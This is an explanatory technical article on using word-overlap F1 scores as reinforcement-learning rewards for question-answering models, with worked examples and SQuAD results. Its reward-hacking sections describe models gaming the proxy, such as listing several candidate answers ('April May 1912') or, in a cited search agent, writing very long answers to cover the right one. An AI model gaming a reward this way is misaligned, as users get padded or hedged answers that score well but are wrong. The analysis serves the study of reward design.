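# Word-overlap (F1) rewards in reinforcement learning for text models, and where they diverge from the intended answer

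## What an F1 reward is and how a model is trained on it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is called the reward. For language models that answer questions, a common reward is F1, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the dataset's reference answer. F1 takes little compute, doesn't require anyone to read the answers, and gives partial credit to answers that are partly right. It was first used to grade finished question-answering systems and only later as a reward.

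People want a correct and usable answer from such a system, but F1 only measures word overlap. That makes it a proxy reward, a measurable score that training optimises in place of the real goal. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward misspecification as a proxy's failure to rank outputs in the same order as the true goal, so that some worse answer outscores a better one. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the real goal stops improving or gets worse, while the score keeps rising.

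### The score and its relatives

The definitions come from reading comprehension. *SQuAD* (2016) introduced a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles and two metrics for grading the answers. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Later definitions, such as the reward definition in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also convert the text to lower case. This clean-up is called normalisation.

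After normalisation, exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 is more forgiving. Suppose the model's answer has $a$ words, the reference has $r$ words, and they share $c$ words. Word precision, $P = c/a$, is the fraction of the model's words that also occur in the reference. Word recall, $R = c/r$, is the fraction of the reference's words that the model produced. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and 0 if no words match:

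$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{a+r}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so padding an answer sharply lowers its F1. A twenty-word answer that contains both words of a two-word reference has perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.18. Word order does not affect the score. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 is used. Definitions differ on whether repeated words count. They do in *SQuAD*, which treats each text as a bag of words, but not in the formula of Wan and colleagues, which uses sets.

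Cover exact match (CEM) is 1 if the normalised reference appears anywhere in the normalised answer, and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside EM and F1 as a more lenient check.

An example from *SQuAD* shows how the three scores behave. When two people answered the same question differently, the difference was mostly an inessential phrase, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Take "the monsoon trough" as the reference, which normalisation cuts to two words:

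| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monsoon trough. | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| movement of the monsoon trough | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| a trough | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

"A trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" get the same F1, which suggests that answers with equal overlap may not be equally correct. Even people don't get full marks. *SQuAD* reports that one person's answers scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 against other people's answers to the same test questions.

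### Why ordinary gradient descent cannot use F1

Most neural networks are trained by gradient descent. The training program computes an error, works out how a small change to each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect that error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Gradient descent can't use F1 as the error because F1 doesn't change smoothly with the weights.

A language model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next word, picks one, and repeats until the text is finished. F1 is computed only on the finished text. If a weight changes slightly, the probabilities also change slightly, but the most probable words nearly always stay the same, and so does the F1 of the text they form. Occasionally a different word becomes the most probable, and F1 jumps. The slope of F1 with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined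 at the jumps, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights.

The average F1 over everything the model might write is better behaved. If the model, with weights $\theta$, produces text $y$ for question $x$ with probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $y^*$ is the reference answer, the expected score is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, F_1(y, y^*)$$

Each probability in this sum changes smoothly with the weights, even though the F1 of each text is fixed. Nobody can add up the sum directly, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ different texts of ten words. But a sample is enough to estimate its gradient. Methods that do this are policy-gradient methods, "policy" being the term for the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over texts. The basic one is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It draws one text $\hat{y}$ from the model and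 uses

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(F_1(\hat{y}, y^*) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

The right-hand factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in which to move the weights to make the sampled text more likely. It is easy to compute because the model assigned a probability to every word it wrote. The bracket sets the sign and size of the step along that direction, so the update makes the text more likely if it scored above the baseline $b$ and less likely if it scored below. F1 enters only as a number, so it doesn't need to be differentiable, and any other score could replace it.

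Without a baseline, the method would still be right on average, but very noisy. F1 is never negative, so training would push up the probability of every sampled answer with any overlap, including poor ones, and learning would rely on good answers getting a bigger push. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) explain in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* why subtracting $b$ can reduce the noise without changing the expected gradient. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so the pushes from $b$ cancel out on average, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled text.

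### Two ways to choose the baseline

Rennie and colleagues set the baseline $b$ to the score of the model's own greedy answer, which the model writes by taking the most probable word at every step, as it would in actual use. The model also samples an answer at random from its probabilities. If the greedy answer has an F1 of 0.5, a sampled answer with 0.67 gets an upward push of 0.17, and one with no overlap gets a downward push of 0.5. Training therefore favours answers that score higher than the model's current greedy answer, and it requires generating one extra answer. *DCN+* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2017) used this baseline with F1 as the reward.

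The usual choice in recent work is a group mean. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer competes with the others. From each score $r_i$ GRPO subtracts the group's mean, $\bar{r}$, then divides by the group's standard deviation, $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

The result, called the advantage, replaces the bracket in the formula above. (The mean includes the answer's own score, which strictly breaks the condition on $b$, but this only rescales the result by a constant.) Suppose five answers have F1 scores of 0, 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 1. The mean is 0.47 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the advantages are about −1.17, −1.17, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.33. With exact match as the reward, the same answers would score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with advantages of −0.5 for the first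 four and 2 for the last. Training would then push the two partly overlapping answers down as much as the two that share no words with the reference.

If all the answers in a group have the same score, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Jayadas and colleagues stress that this holds however many of the answers were wrong. Identical scores are more likely with a reward that is nearly always 0 than with one that takes many values, which is a practical reason to prefer F1 to exact match. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question, Wan and colleagues used 8, and Jayadas and colleagues used 5.

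GRPO also reuses answers from a slightly older version of the model. To correct for this, it weights each update by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow range around 1 to limit how far a single batch can move the model.

### The KL penalty

Clipping limits each step, but many small steps can still carry a model a long way. Many training runs therefore add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which charges the model for drifting from a fixed reference model, usually the one it started as:

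$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is the average, over texts sampled from the trained model, of the log ratio of each text's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours texts that the reference model would rarely write. This term is useful with an F1 reward because F1 ignores word order and so doesn't penalise bad grammar. A fluent reference model gives scrambled text a very low probability, so the term discourages the trained model from writing it. The term also limits how far training can optimise a flawed proxy.

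The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and researchers choose it by trial and error. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, Jayadas and colleagues used 0.001, and Wan and colleagues left the penalty out.

### Likelihood training, and why researchers added a metric

Before any of this, a language model has normally gone through likelihood training, also known as cross-entropy training, which raises the probability the model gives to the reference text. The loss, which gradient descent can minimise directly, is

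$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

where $y^*_t$ is the $t$-th word of the reference. The two kinds of training are closer than they look. Both move the weights along the gradient of a text's log-probability. Likelihood training takes the text from the dataset and always gives it a weight of 1. Reinforcement learning takes the text from the model and lets the score decide the weight.

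The idea of adding a metric as a reward goes back to *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), which covered summaries, translations and image captions. One of the paper's two reasons was that training and evaluation measure different things. The loss trains the model to reproduce one particular text word by word, while researchers graded the finished systems with overlap scores that count shared word sequences, BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. Xiong and colleagues later made the same complaint about question answering, where the likelihood loss penalises answers that overlap with the reference and are sometimes just as accurate.

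The other reason was what Ranzato and colleagues called exposure bias. In likelihood training, the model always predicts the next word after a correct beginning taken from the reference. In use, it has to continue from its own words. One bad word puts it in a position it never met in training, which leads to more errors. A model that trains on texts it has sampled itself gets practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Exposure bias probably matters less for an answer of two or three words than for a summary, because errors have fewer words over which to accumulate.

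Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, to converge from a random start, because a random model almost never writes anything worth rewarding. They first trained the model on likelihood, then used the reward for only the last two or three words of each text, and gradually extended it to the whole text. Compared with likelihood training alone, this raised ROUGE-2, which measures recall of two-word sequences, from 13.01 to 16.22 on news headlines, and BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-to-English translation.

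In the same experiments, the headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, while the model trained on likelihood alone scored 8.16. The gain in ROUGE came with a loss in BLEU, even though both metrics count overlap with the same reference headlines.

Metric rewards nevertheless spread quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) describe their use in Google's translation system, which was trained on BLEU, and in summarisers trained on ROUGE. They also point out that once the test metric becomes the training target, it is no longer a good measure of the resulting model, and researchers need a new one.

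F1 became a common reward in 2025 with search agents, language models that send queries to a search engine, read the results and then answer. Wan and colleagues list seven search agents from that year that were trained on F1. Others, such as Search-R1, used exact match. In Jayadas and colleagues' setup, a run can include up to ten turns of searching and answering and up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward scores only the short answer at the end. GRPO then applies that one score to every token the model wrote, including its search queries.

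## Where F1 and correctness come apart, worked out on small examples

F1 gives every word the same weight, whether or not the answer depends on it. This causes most of its scoring errors, and a single question shows how those errors affect the model during training.

Xiong and colleagues used a question about basketball to argue for an F1 reward. A passage reports that some people rank the Golden State Warriors team of 2017 among the greatest in NBA history. The question asks which team that is, and the reference answer is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". "Warriors" would also be correct, but likelihood training treats it as no better than "history", another word from the same sentence. The reference has six words after normalisation, so under F1 "Warriors" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and "history" scores 0.

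The trouble starts with the other answers a model might write. Suppose a GRPO group contains these five:

| Answer | Correct? | F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Golden State Warriors team of 2016 | no | 10/12 = 0.83 | +1.39 |
| Golden State Warriors | yes | 6/9 = 0.67 | +0.91 |
| Warriors | yes | 2/7 = 0.29 | −0.21 |
| history | no | 0 | −1.05 |
| NBA | no | 0 | −1.05 |

The five F1 scores have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.34. The wrong-year answer gets the largest positive advantage, while the correct answer "Warriors" gets a negative one, so training discourages it. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones would have given both correct answers an advantage of +1.22 and the other three −0.82. Exact match would have scored all five 0, so the model would have learned nothing from them.

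Wan and colleagues divide by one less than the number of answers when computing the standard deviation. That would give advantages of +1.25 for the wrong year and −0.19 for "Warriors", with the same signs as before. The other answers in the group can change the sign, though. If a third answer with no overlap replaced the wrong year, the mean would drop to 0.19 and "Warriors" would get a positive advantage. Training may therefore reinforce a short correct answer early on, when most of its competitors are poor, and discourage it later, once the model regularly writes longer answers with more overlap.

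A language model that writes its answer word by word can make the 2016 mistake, but Xiong and colleagues' model couldn't have, because it answered by selecting a span of the passage, and this passage doesn't mention 2016.

### Credit for wrong answers, lost credit for right ones

Wan and colleagues compared F1 with a language model's judgments on 1,176 question-answer pairs and collected cases where the two disagreed. The changed number, changed name and synonym examples below come from that collection. The alias example comes from *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the rules of trivia competitions to automatic grading. The other two examples are hypothetical.

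| Error | Reference answer | Model's answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, changed number | June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | 0.67 |
| Wrong, changed name | Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 |
| Wrong, added "not" | safe during pregnancy | not safe during pregnancy | 0.86 |
| Right, synonym | a commercial | Through advertisements | 0 |
| Right, alias | Joe Biden | Joseph Biden | 0.5 |
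| Right, full sentence | the Golden State Warriors team of 2017 | Some people consider the Golden State Warriors team of 2017 one of the greatest NBA teams. | 0.6 |

Every wrong answer in the table outscores every right one. An answer that copies an $r$-word reference with one word wrong has $r-1$ matches, for an F1 of $(r-1)/r$. That is 0.5 for a two-word reference, 0.83 for six words and 0.9 for ten. The penalty for a wrong word shrinks as the reference gets longer, even if it makes the whole answer false. Adding a "not" lowers F1 even less, because all $r$ reference words still match and F1 is $2r/(2r+1)$.

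Leaving words out of a correct answer lowers F1 more than adding the same number of extra words. An answer that keeps $k$ of the $r$ reference words and adds none scores $2k/(k+r)$. On the Warriors question, a correct answer that only omits words must keep at least five of the six reference words to score higher than the answer with the wrong year.

Word order can also make an answer wrong without affecting its score. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about classes of computational problems. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the model's answer is "P is not equal to NP". The answer makes a different claim, but five of its six words match the reference, so its F1 is 0.83.

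Changing the F1 cut-off wouldn't solve this, because a correct answer and an incorrect one can have the same score. Li and colleagues compare the Biden alias with the answer "2021" to a question about when Biden became president, where the reference is "Jan 20, 2021". Both answers score 0.5, but Li and colleagues' rules accept the alias and reject the bare year because dates must be exact. F1 also ignores the question, which can determine whether a missing word matters. Bulian and colleagues give the example of answering "secondary school" when the reference is "secondary school teachers". The answer is fine for a question about which types of teachers are retiring but wrong for one about who is retiring, and F1 is 0.8 in both cases.

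Some correct answers lose credit because of formatting. Wan and colleagues report an F1 of 0 for "56,000" against "56000", and for "Second" against "2". A scoring program that deletes the comma would give the first pair full marks, but matching the second would require a list of equivalent forms.

Extra reference answers help here because F1 takes the best match among them. Bulian and colleagues scored three question-answering systems against a single reference and then against all available references, three on average. The larger set raised each system's F1 by about 7.5 points. But extra references don't lower a wrong answer's score, and they may raise it because the answer has more texts to overlap with.

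### The best answer for an unsure model

A model that is unsure of the answer faces a different problem. The text with the highest expected F1 may be one that no reader would accept. Suppose that, from everything the model has to go on, "April 1912" and "May 1912" are equally likely to be the reference:

| Answer | F1 if April is right | F1 if May is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1912 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
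| April May 1912 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| April or May 1912 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1912 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is the garbled "April May 1912". The readable version with "or" scores lower than a guess because "or" counts as a wrong word. Admitting ignorance earns nothing. Some datasets give credit for declining to answer, but only on questions that have no answer. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes such a rule for QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation.

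If the model assigns April probability $p$, committing to April gives an average reward of $p + (1-p)/2 = (1+p)/2$. This exceeds 0.80 only when $p$ is greater than 0.6.

GRPO would push in the same direction. In a group with one each of "April 1912", "May 1912" and "April May 1912", the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.77, whichever month is right. The two-month answer beats the mean by 0.03 every time. A single month scores either 0.23 above the mean or 0.27 below it, which is slightly below on average. Over many such questions, training would make the two-month answer more common, but only if the model writes it to begin with. A fluent model rarely would, and a KL penalty makes such answers even rarer.

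The general rule is easiest to derive for one-word answers. Let the candidates have probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge p_3 \ge \dots$ of being the reference. A list of $k$ words that includes the reference has a recall of 1 and a precision of $1/k$, so its F1 is $2/(k+1)$. A list without it scores 0. For a given length, the best list therefore contains the $k$ most probable candidates, and its expected score is

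$$E_k = \frac{2}{k+1}\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k)$$

Naming one candidate earns $p_1$ and naming two earns $\tfrac{2}{3}(p_1+p_2)$, so two beat one when $p_2 > p_1/2$, that is, when the second candidate is more than half as probable as the first. In general, $E_{k+1} > E_k$ when

$$p_{k+1} > \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_k}{k+1} = \frac{E_k}{2}$$

Adding another candidate to a list raises the expected F1 if the candidate's probability is more than half the list's current expected F1. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, listing only the most likely one gives an expected F1 of 0.50, listing the top two gives 0.53, and listing all three gives 0.50, so the best answer lists two.

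The same rule appears in older work on classifiers, programs that attach labels to items. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with accurate probabilities gets its best F1 by accepting every label whose probability exceeds half of that best F1. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) cites a 1995 theorem by Lewis that the best set always consists of the most probable labels, if the labels are independent. (Competing answers to one question aren't independent, but the conclusion still holds for them because F1 depends only on the list's length and whether it contains the reference.) *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) covers the general case, where the true answer can follow any probability distribution.

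Lipton and colleagues also found that a classifier with no information gets its best F1 by labelling every example positive. Similarly, a model that is uncertain of the right answer can score higher by listing many candidates, and the advantage grows with its uncertainty. If ten one-word candidates are equally likely, naming one earns 0.10 on average and naming all ten earns 0.18.

Exact match gives every such list 0, so the best answer under that reward is the most probable one. Cover exact match ignores extra words, so it puts no limit on the length of a list. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that a search agent learned to write very long answers to include the right one, under a reward the paper calls exact match. True exact match would have scored those answers 0, so the reward was probably closer to cover exact match. F1 gives partial credit to a list that contains the right answer, but lowers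 the score for each extra word. Likelihood training doesn't favour lists, because its optimum gives each month a probability of one half.

### When a proxy counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of this kind of conflict. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its average true reward. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

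$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. F1 is hackable on the Warriors question if the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy that always answers "Golden State Warriors" gets an F1 of 0.67 and a true reward of 1, while a policy that always gives the wrong year gets an F1 of 0.83 and a true reward of 0.

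Skalse and colleagues prove that repairs such as filtering out answers like the wrong year almost never work if policies can choose at random among their actions with any probabilities. A proxy is then unhackable only if it gives every policy the same reward, if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if the true reward is the same for every policy.

Suppose the only possible answers to the Warriors question are "Golden State Warriors", "Warriors" and "history". F1 ranks both correct answers above "history", the wrong one, but it can still favor a less accurate policy. A policy that answers "Golden State Warriors" half the time and "history" the other half has an average F1 of 0.33 and is right half the time. One that always answers "Warriors" is always right, but its F1 is only 0.29. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises F1 and halves the accuracy.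 A language model in training is always a mixture like the first policy, since it gives some probability to many answers.

Under a definition this strict, nearly every proxy in use is hackable. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Training may never make a harmful switch, even if one exists.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a hackable proxy relative to a base policy, which could be the model before reinforcement learning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

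A model that knows the reference answer maximises F1 by giving it, but a model that is unsure can score higher by listing several candidates. Suppose the base policy answers "April 1912" or "May 1912" at random, and each is correct half the time. Its F1 is 1 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, so F1 correlates perfectly with correctness on its answers. However, the policy that maximises F1 always writes "April May 1912", which scores 0.8 whichever month is correct, while guessing averages 0.75. If the true reward counts that answer as wrong, accuracy drops from 50% to zero. The drop can't be predicted from the correlation, because the base policy never listed both months.

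### How often F1 and people disagree

In the first large measurement, Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of answers from question-answering systems on *SQuAD*, excluding answers that exactly matched a reference. Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the system's answer, and judged whether the answer could replace the reference. They accepted 55% of the pairs, even though exact match would score every pair 0.

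On a separate test portion, F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 agreed with the raters 76% of the time. A cut-off tuned on the training portion raised this to 83%. Exact match agreed 55% of the time, but only because it rejected every pair and the raters rejected 55% of them.

The raters' judgements also cast doubt on partial credit. Bulian and colleagues write that F1 gives a "false impression of graduality", because the raters found a similar share of equivalent answers at every F1 level above zero. An answer scoring 0.6 was about as likely to be right as one scoring 0.3. Yet partial credit is a large part of F1's appeal as a reward. *SAAS* (2026), for instance, trains a search agent on F1 because it gives "a smoother accuracy signal" than a score of 0 or 1. F1 does give a wider range of scores, but the differences between them may not reflect accuracy.

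F1 looks much more accurate when averaged over a whole test set. The strongest system in the study had an average F1 of 95.0, and human judges rated 96.8% of its answers correct. F1's errors on individual answers can partly cancel out in an average, but they matter more in training because the reward applies to each answer separately.

Agreement is weaker for language models, which phrase their answers more freely. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, labelled 1,288 answers by eight models to questions from four reading-comprehension datasets. The correlation with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1 with a cut-off of 0.5. For F1, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 depending on the answering model. The best model judge, a language model that compares the answer with the reference, reached 0.85. One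 model never matched a reference exactly, often because it added a unit to a plain number, as in "38 years".

The type of question matters too. Li and colleagues found that both scores agree well with people on two standard sets of short factual questions, but less well on harder sets with longer answers. Ho and colleagues also used one of those standard sets, HotpotQA, among their four, so the answering model's style probably matters as much as the questions.

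The newest figures are similar. *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken factual questions in Telugu, reports rank correlations with human ratings of 0.86 for its best model judge, 0.49 for F1, and below 0.5 for exact match. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had people label answers to trivia questions, then sorted automatic scorers into groups by how well their accept-or-reject decisions matched the labels. For answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, exact match was in the bad group, F1 with a cut-off of 0.2 was in the medium group, and two model judges were in the good group. ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in order, was in the good group with a cut-off of 0.1 but in the medium group with a cut-off of 0.3.

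The advantage of low cut-offs suggests that most of the disagreement came from right answers with too little overlap, rather than wrong answers with high overlap, like the Warriors of 2016. Ho and colleagues also found that lower cut-offs worked better. Lowering the F1 cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the correlation to 0.45, while raising the cut-off to 0.8 reduced the correlation to 0.24.

None of these studies set out to test models trained on an F1 reward, and that training may well change the mix of errors. It teaches a model to answer in the short style of the references, which should recover much of the lost credit. It also reinforces any high-overlap wrong answers the model writes, so the agreement between F1 and correctness measured before training may be a poor guide to their agreement afterwards.

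## Span extraction on SQuAD: F1 reward mixed with likelihood training

Two reading-comprehension systems from 2017 used F1 as a reward for models that could only copy answers from a passage, so the models had far fewer ways to exploit the score than a language model has. In both systems, the reward raised both F1 and exact match by a point or less.

### Marking an answer in a passage

In span extraction, a model receives a question and a passage and answers by marking the first and last words of a continuous stretch of the passage. The people who wrote the *SQuAD* questions answered them in the same way, by highlighting the smallest part of the passage that answered the question.

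The model gives every position in the passage one probability of being the start and another of being the end. DCN+, the model that Xiong and colleagues built, does this in several rounds. It feeds its most probable start and end back in, predicts again, and stops when the marks no longer move or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds. If the reference answer starts at position $s$ and ends at position $e$, the likelihood loss is a sum over the rounds $t$:

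$$L_{\text{ce}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \big(\log p_t^{\text{start}}(s) + \log p_t^{\text{end}}(e)\big)$$

This loss depends only on positions, which is why Xiong and colleagues object to how it treats "Warriors" and "history". The problem is clearest when the reference's words occur twice in the passage. A model that selects the other occurrence gets a perfect score on both exact match and F1, but the loss penalises it as if it had selected unrelated text.

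The complaint about likelihood training is strongest for answers that share neither end with the reference. The loss has separate terms for the start and end positions, so a model that favours the right start and the wrong end already has a lower loss than one that gets both wrong.

### The mixed objective step by step

For each training question, DCN+ goes through these steps:

1. The model samples a start and an end from its probabilities in every round. The last pair marks the sampled answer, $\hat{y}$.
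2. The training program computes the F1 of the sampled answer against the reference, $y^*$.
3. The program subtracts the F1 of the model's greedy answer, $y^g$, which marks the most probable positions, and uses the difference in a REINFORCE update.
4. The program adds the likelihood loss, which always pulls towards the reference positions.

Steps 1 to 3 minimise the reinforcement learning loss

$$L_{\text{rl}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_1(\hat{y}, y^*) - F_1(y^g, y^*)\big]$$

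and step 4 combines the two losses:

$$L = \frac{1}{2\sigma_{\text{ce}}^2} L_{\text{ce}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_{\text{rl}}^2} L_{\text{rl}} + \log \sigma_{\text{ce}}^2 + \log \sigma_{\text{rl}}^2$$

The two $\sigma$ values are learned along with the network's weights. A larger $\sigma$ shrinks the contribution of its loss. The logarithm terms grow with $\sigma$, which keeps training from lowering the total just by making both $\sigma$ values large.

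For a fixed positive loss $\ell$, the total is lowest at $\sigma^2 = \ell/2$, which gives that loss a weight of $1/\ell$. A likelihood loss of 2 would get a weight of 0.5, and a reinforcement learning loss of 0.1 would get a weight of 10. The learned weights therefore even out the sizes of the two losses. They have nothing to do with which loss is the better guide to a correct answer. (The scheme also assumes that the losses are positive. If sampled answers beat greedy ones on average, $L_{\text{rl}}$ is negative and the formula favours an ever larger weight for it.)

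### What the F1 term added

On the SQuAD development set, DCN+ scored 74.5% exact match and 83.1% F1 with the mixed objective. With the likelihood loss alone, the same network scored 73.8% and 82.1%. The development set has 10,570 questions, so the gain in exact match is about 74 questions. The new encoder, the part of the network that reads the question and passage, had a larger effect. Removing it lowered exact match by 1.4 points and F1 by 1.6.

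Most of the F1 gain came from extra exact matches, and the rest came from more overlap in answers that still weren't exact. Every exact match has an F1 of 1, so subtracting the exact-match score from F1 leaves the points contributed by inexact answers. Those points rose from 8.3 to 8.6 while the share of inexact answers fell from 26.2% to 25.5%, so the average F1 of an inexact answer rose from about 0.32 to about 0.34.

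Xiong and colleagues report that it was "extremely difficult to learn the policy" from the F1 reward without the likelihood term, and they blame the large space of possible answers. A rough count supports this explanation. A 120-word passage contains 7,260 spans. If the reference is three words from the middle of the passage, and those words occur nowhere else, only 39 spans have an F1 of 0.5 or more. An untrained model will seldom sample one of them. When the sampled and greedy answers both score 0, the model learns nothing from the reward.

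The likelihood loss gives the model the correct answer positions for every question. When trained with both terms, DCN+ did worse than the likelihood-only version at first but soon overtook it. Other systems of the time, including a summariser, finished likelihood training before introducing a reward. Xiong and colleagues used both from the start because they thought heavy pretraining would limit what the model tried later.

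### A baseline that never pushes an answer down

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, found a fault in the greedy baseline. Their example question asks which team represented the American Football Conference at Super Bowl 50. The reference answer is "Denver Broncos", which immediately follows the word "champion" in the passage.

Suppose the model samples "champion Denver Broncos", and its greedy answer is "Denver Broncos". The sampled answer has an F1 of 0.8 and the greedy answer 1, so the difference is −0.2. The update correctly makes "champion" less likely as the start, but it also wrongly makes "Broncos" less likely as the end. Hu and colleagues call this convergence suppression.

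Their fix, dynamic-critical reinforcement learning, compares the same two answers but always pushes up the better one, by the size of the difference:

$$\text{update} = \big|F_1(\hat{y}, y^*) - F_1(y^g, y^*)\big|\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{\text{better}})$$

Three cases show how this differs from the greedy baseline:

| Sampled answer (F1) | Greedy answer (F1) | Greedy baseline | Dynamic baseline |
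|---|---|---|---|
| champion Denver Broncos (0.8) | Denver Broncos (1) | sampled answer down by 0.2 | greedy answer up by 0.2 |
| Denver Broncos (1) | champion Denver Broncos (0.8) | sampled answer up by 0.2 | sampled answer up by 0.2 |
| Carolina Panthers (0) | champion Denver Broncos (0.8) | sampled answer down by 0.8 | greedy answer up by 0.8 |

The last row shows a drawback of the fix. The update strongly reinforces the greedy answer, including its unneeded word, only because the sampled answer was worse. Updates with the dynamic baseline always favour the better of the two answers, but they no longer follow the gradient of the expected F1. Updates with the greedy baseline do follow it on average, so an unhelpful update from one sample is offset by updates from others.

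Hu and colleagues trained on likelihood until the model converged. They then fine-tuned it with the reward and the likelihood loss together, using the same learned weights as DCN+, until F1 on the development set stopped rising. Their ablation compares the two baselines on one network. The last column is worked out from the other two, as for DCN+:

| Training of the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | EM | F1 | Average F1 of inexact answers |
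|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 78.2 | 85.4 | 0.33 |
| With F1 reward, greedy baseline | 78.5 | 85.8 | 0.34 |
| With F1 reward, dynamic baseline | 78.9 | 86.3 | 0.35 |

The dynamic baseline roughly doubled the gain from the reward, but the differences are small. The results with the two baselines differ by about 42 questions, and the table gives a single figure for each version, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

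### Whether the answers got better

Exact match rose along with F1 in both systems. Padding and listing don't raise exact match, so this is the best evidence that the reward did some good. However, neither paper had people judge the answers.

Some of the gain may come from trimming extra words from answers that were already right. Hu and colleagues print three questions that the models trained with the two baselines answered differently. On one, the dynamic-baseline model gave the right number of interceptions and the greedy-baseline model gave a wrong one. Another asks which high-maintenance part Tesla's motor did without. The greedy-baseline model answered "constantly servicing and replacing mechanical brushes", and the dynamic-baseline model answered "mechanical brushes". A reader would learn the same thing from either answer, but the shorter one raises F1 from 0.5 to 1 and exact match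 from 0 to 1.

Human ratings of other span models give an idea of how much a one-point gain is worth. Bulian and colleagues compared the scores of three such models with human judgements of their answers:

| Model | EM | F1 | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

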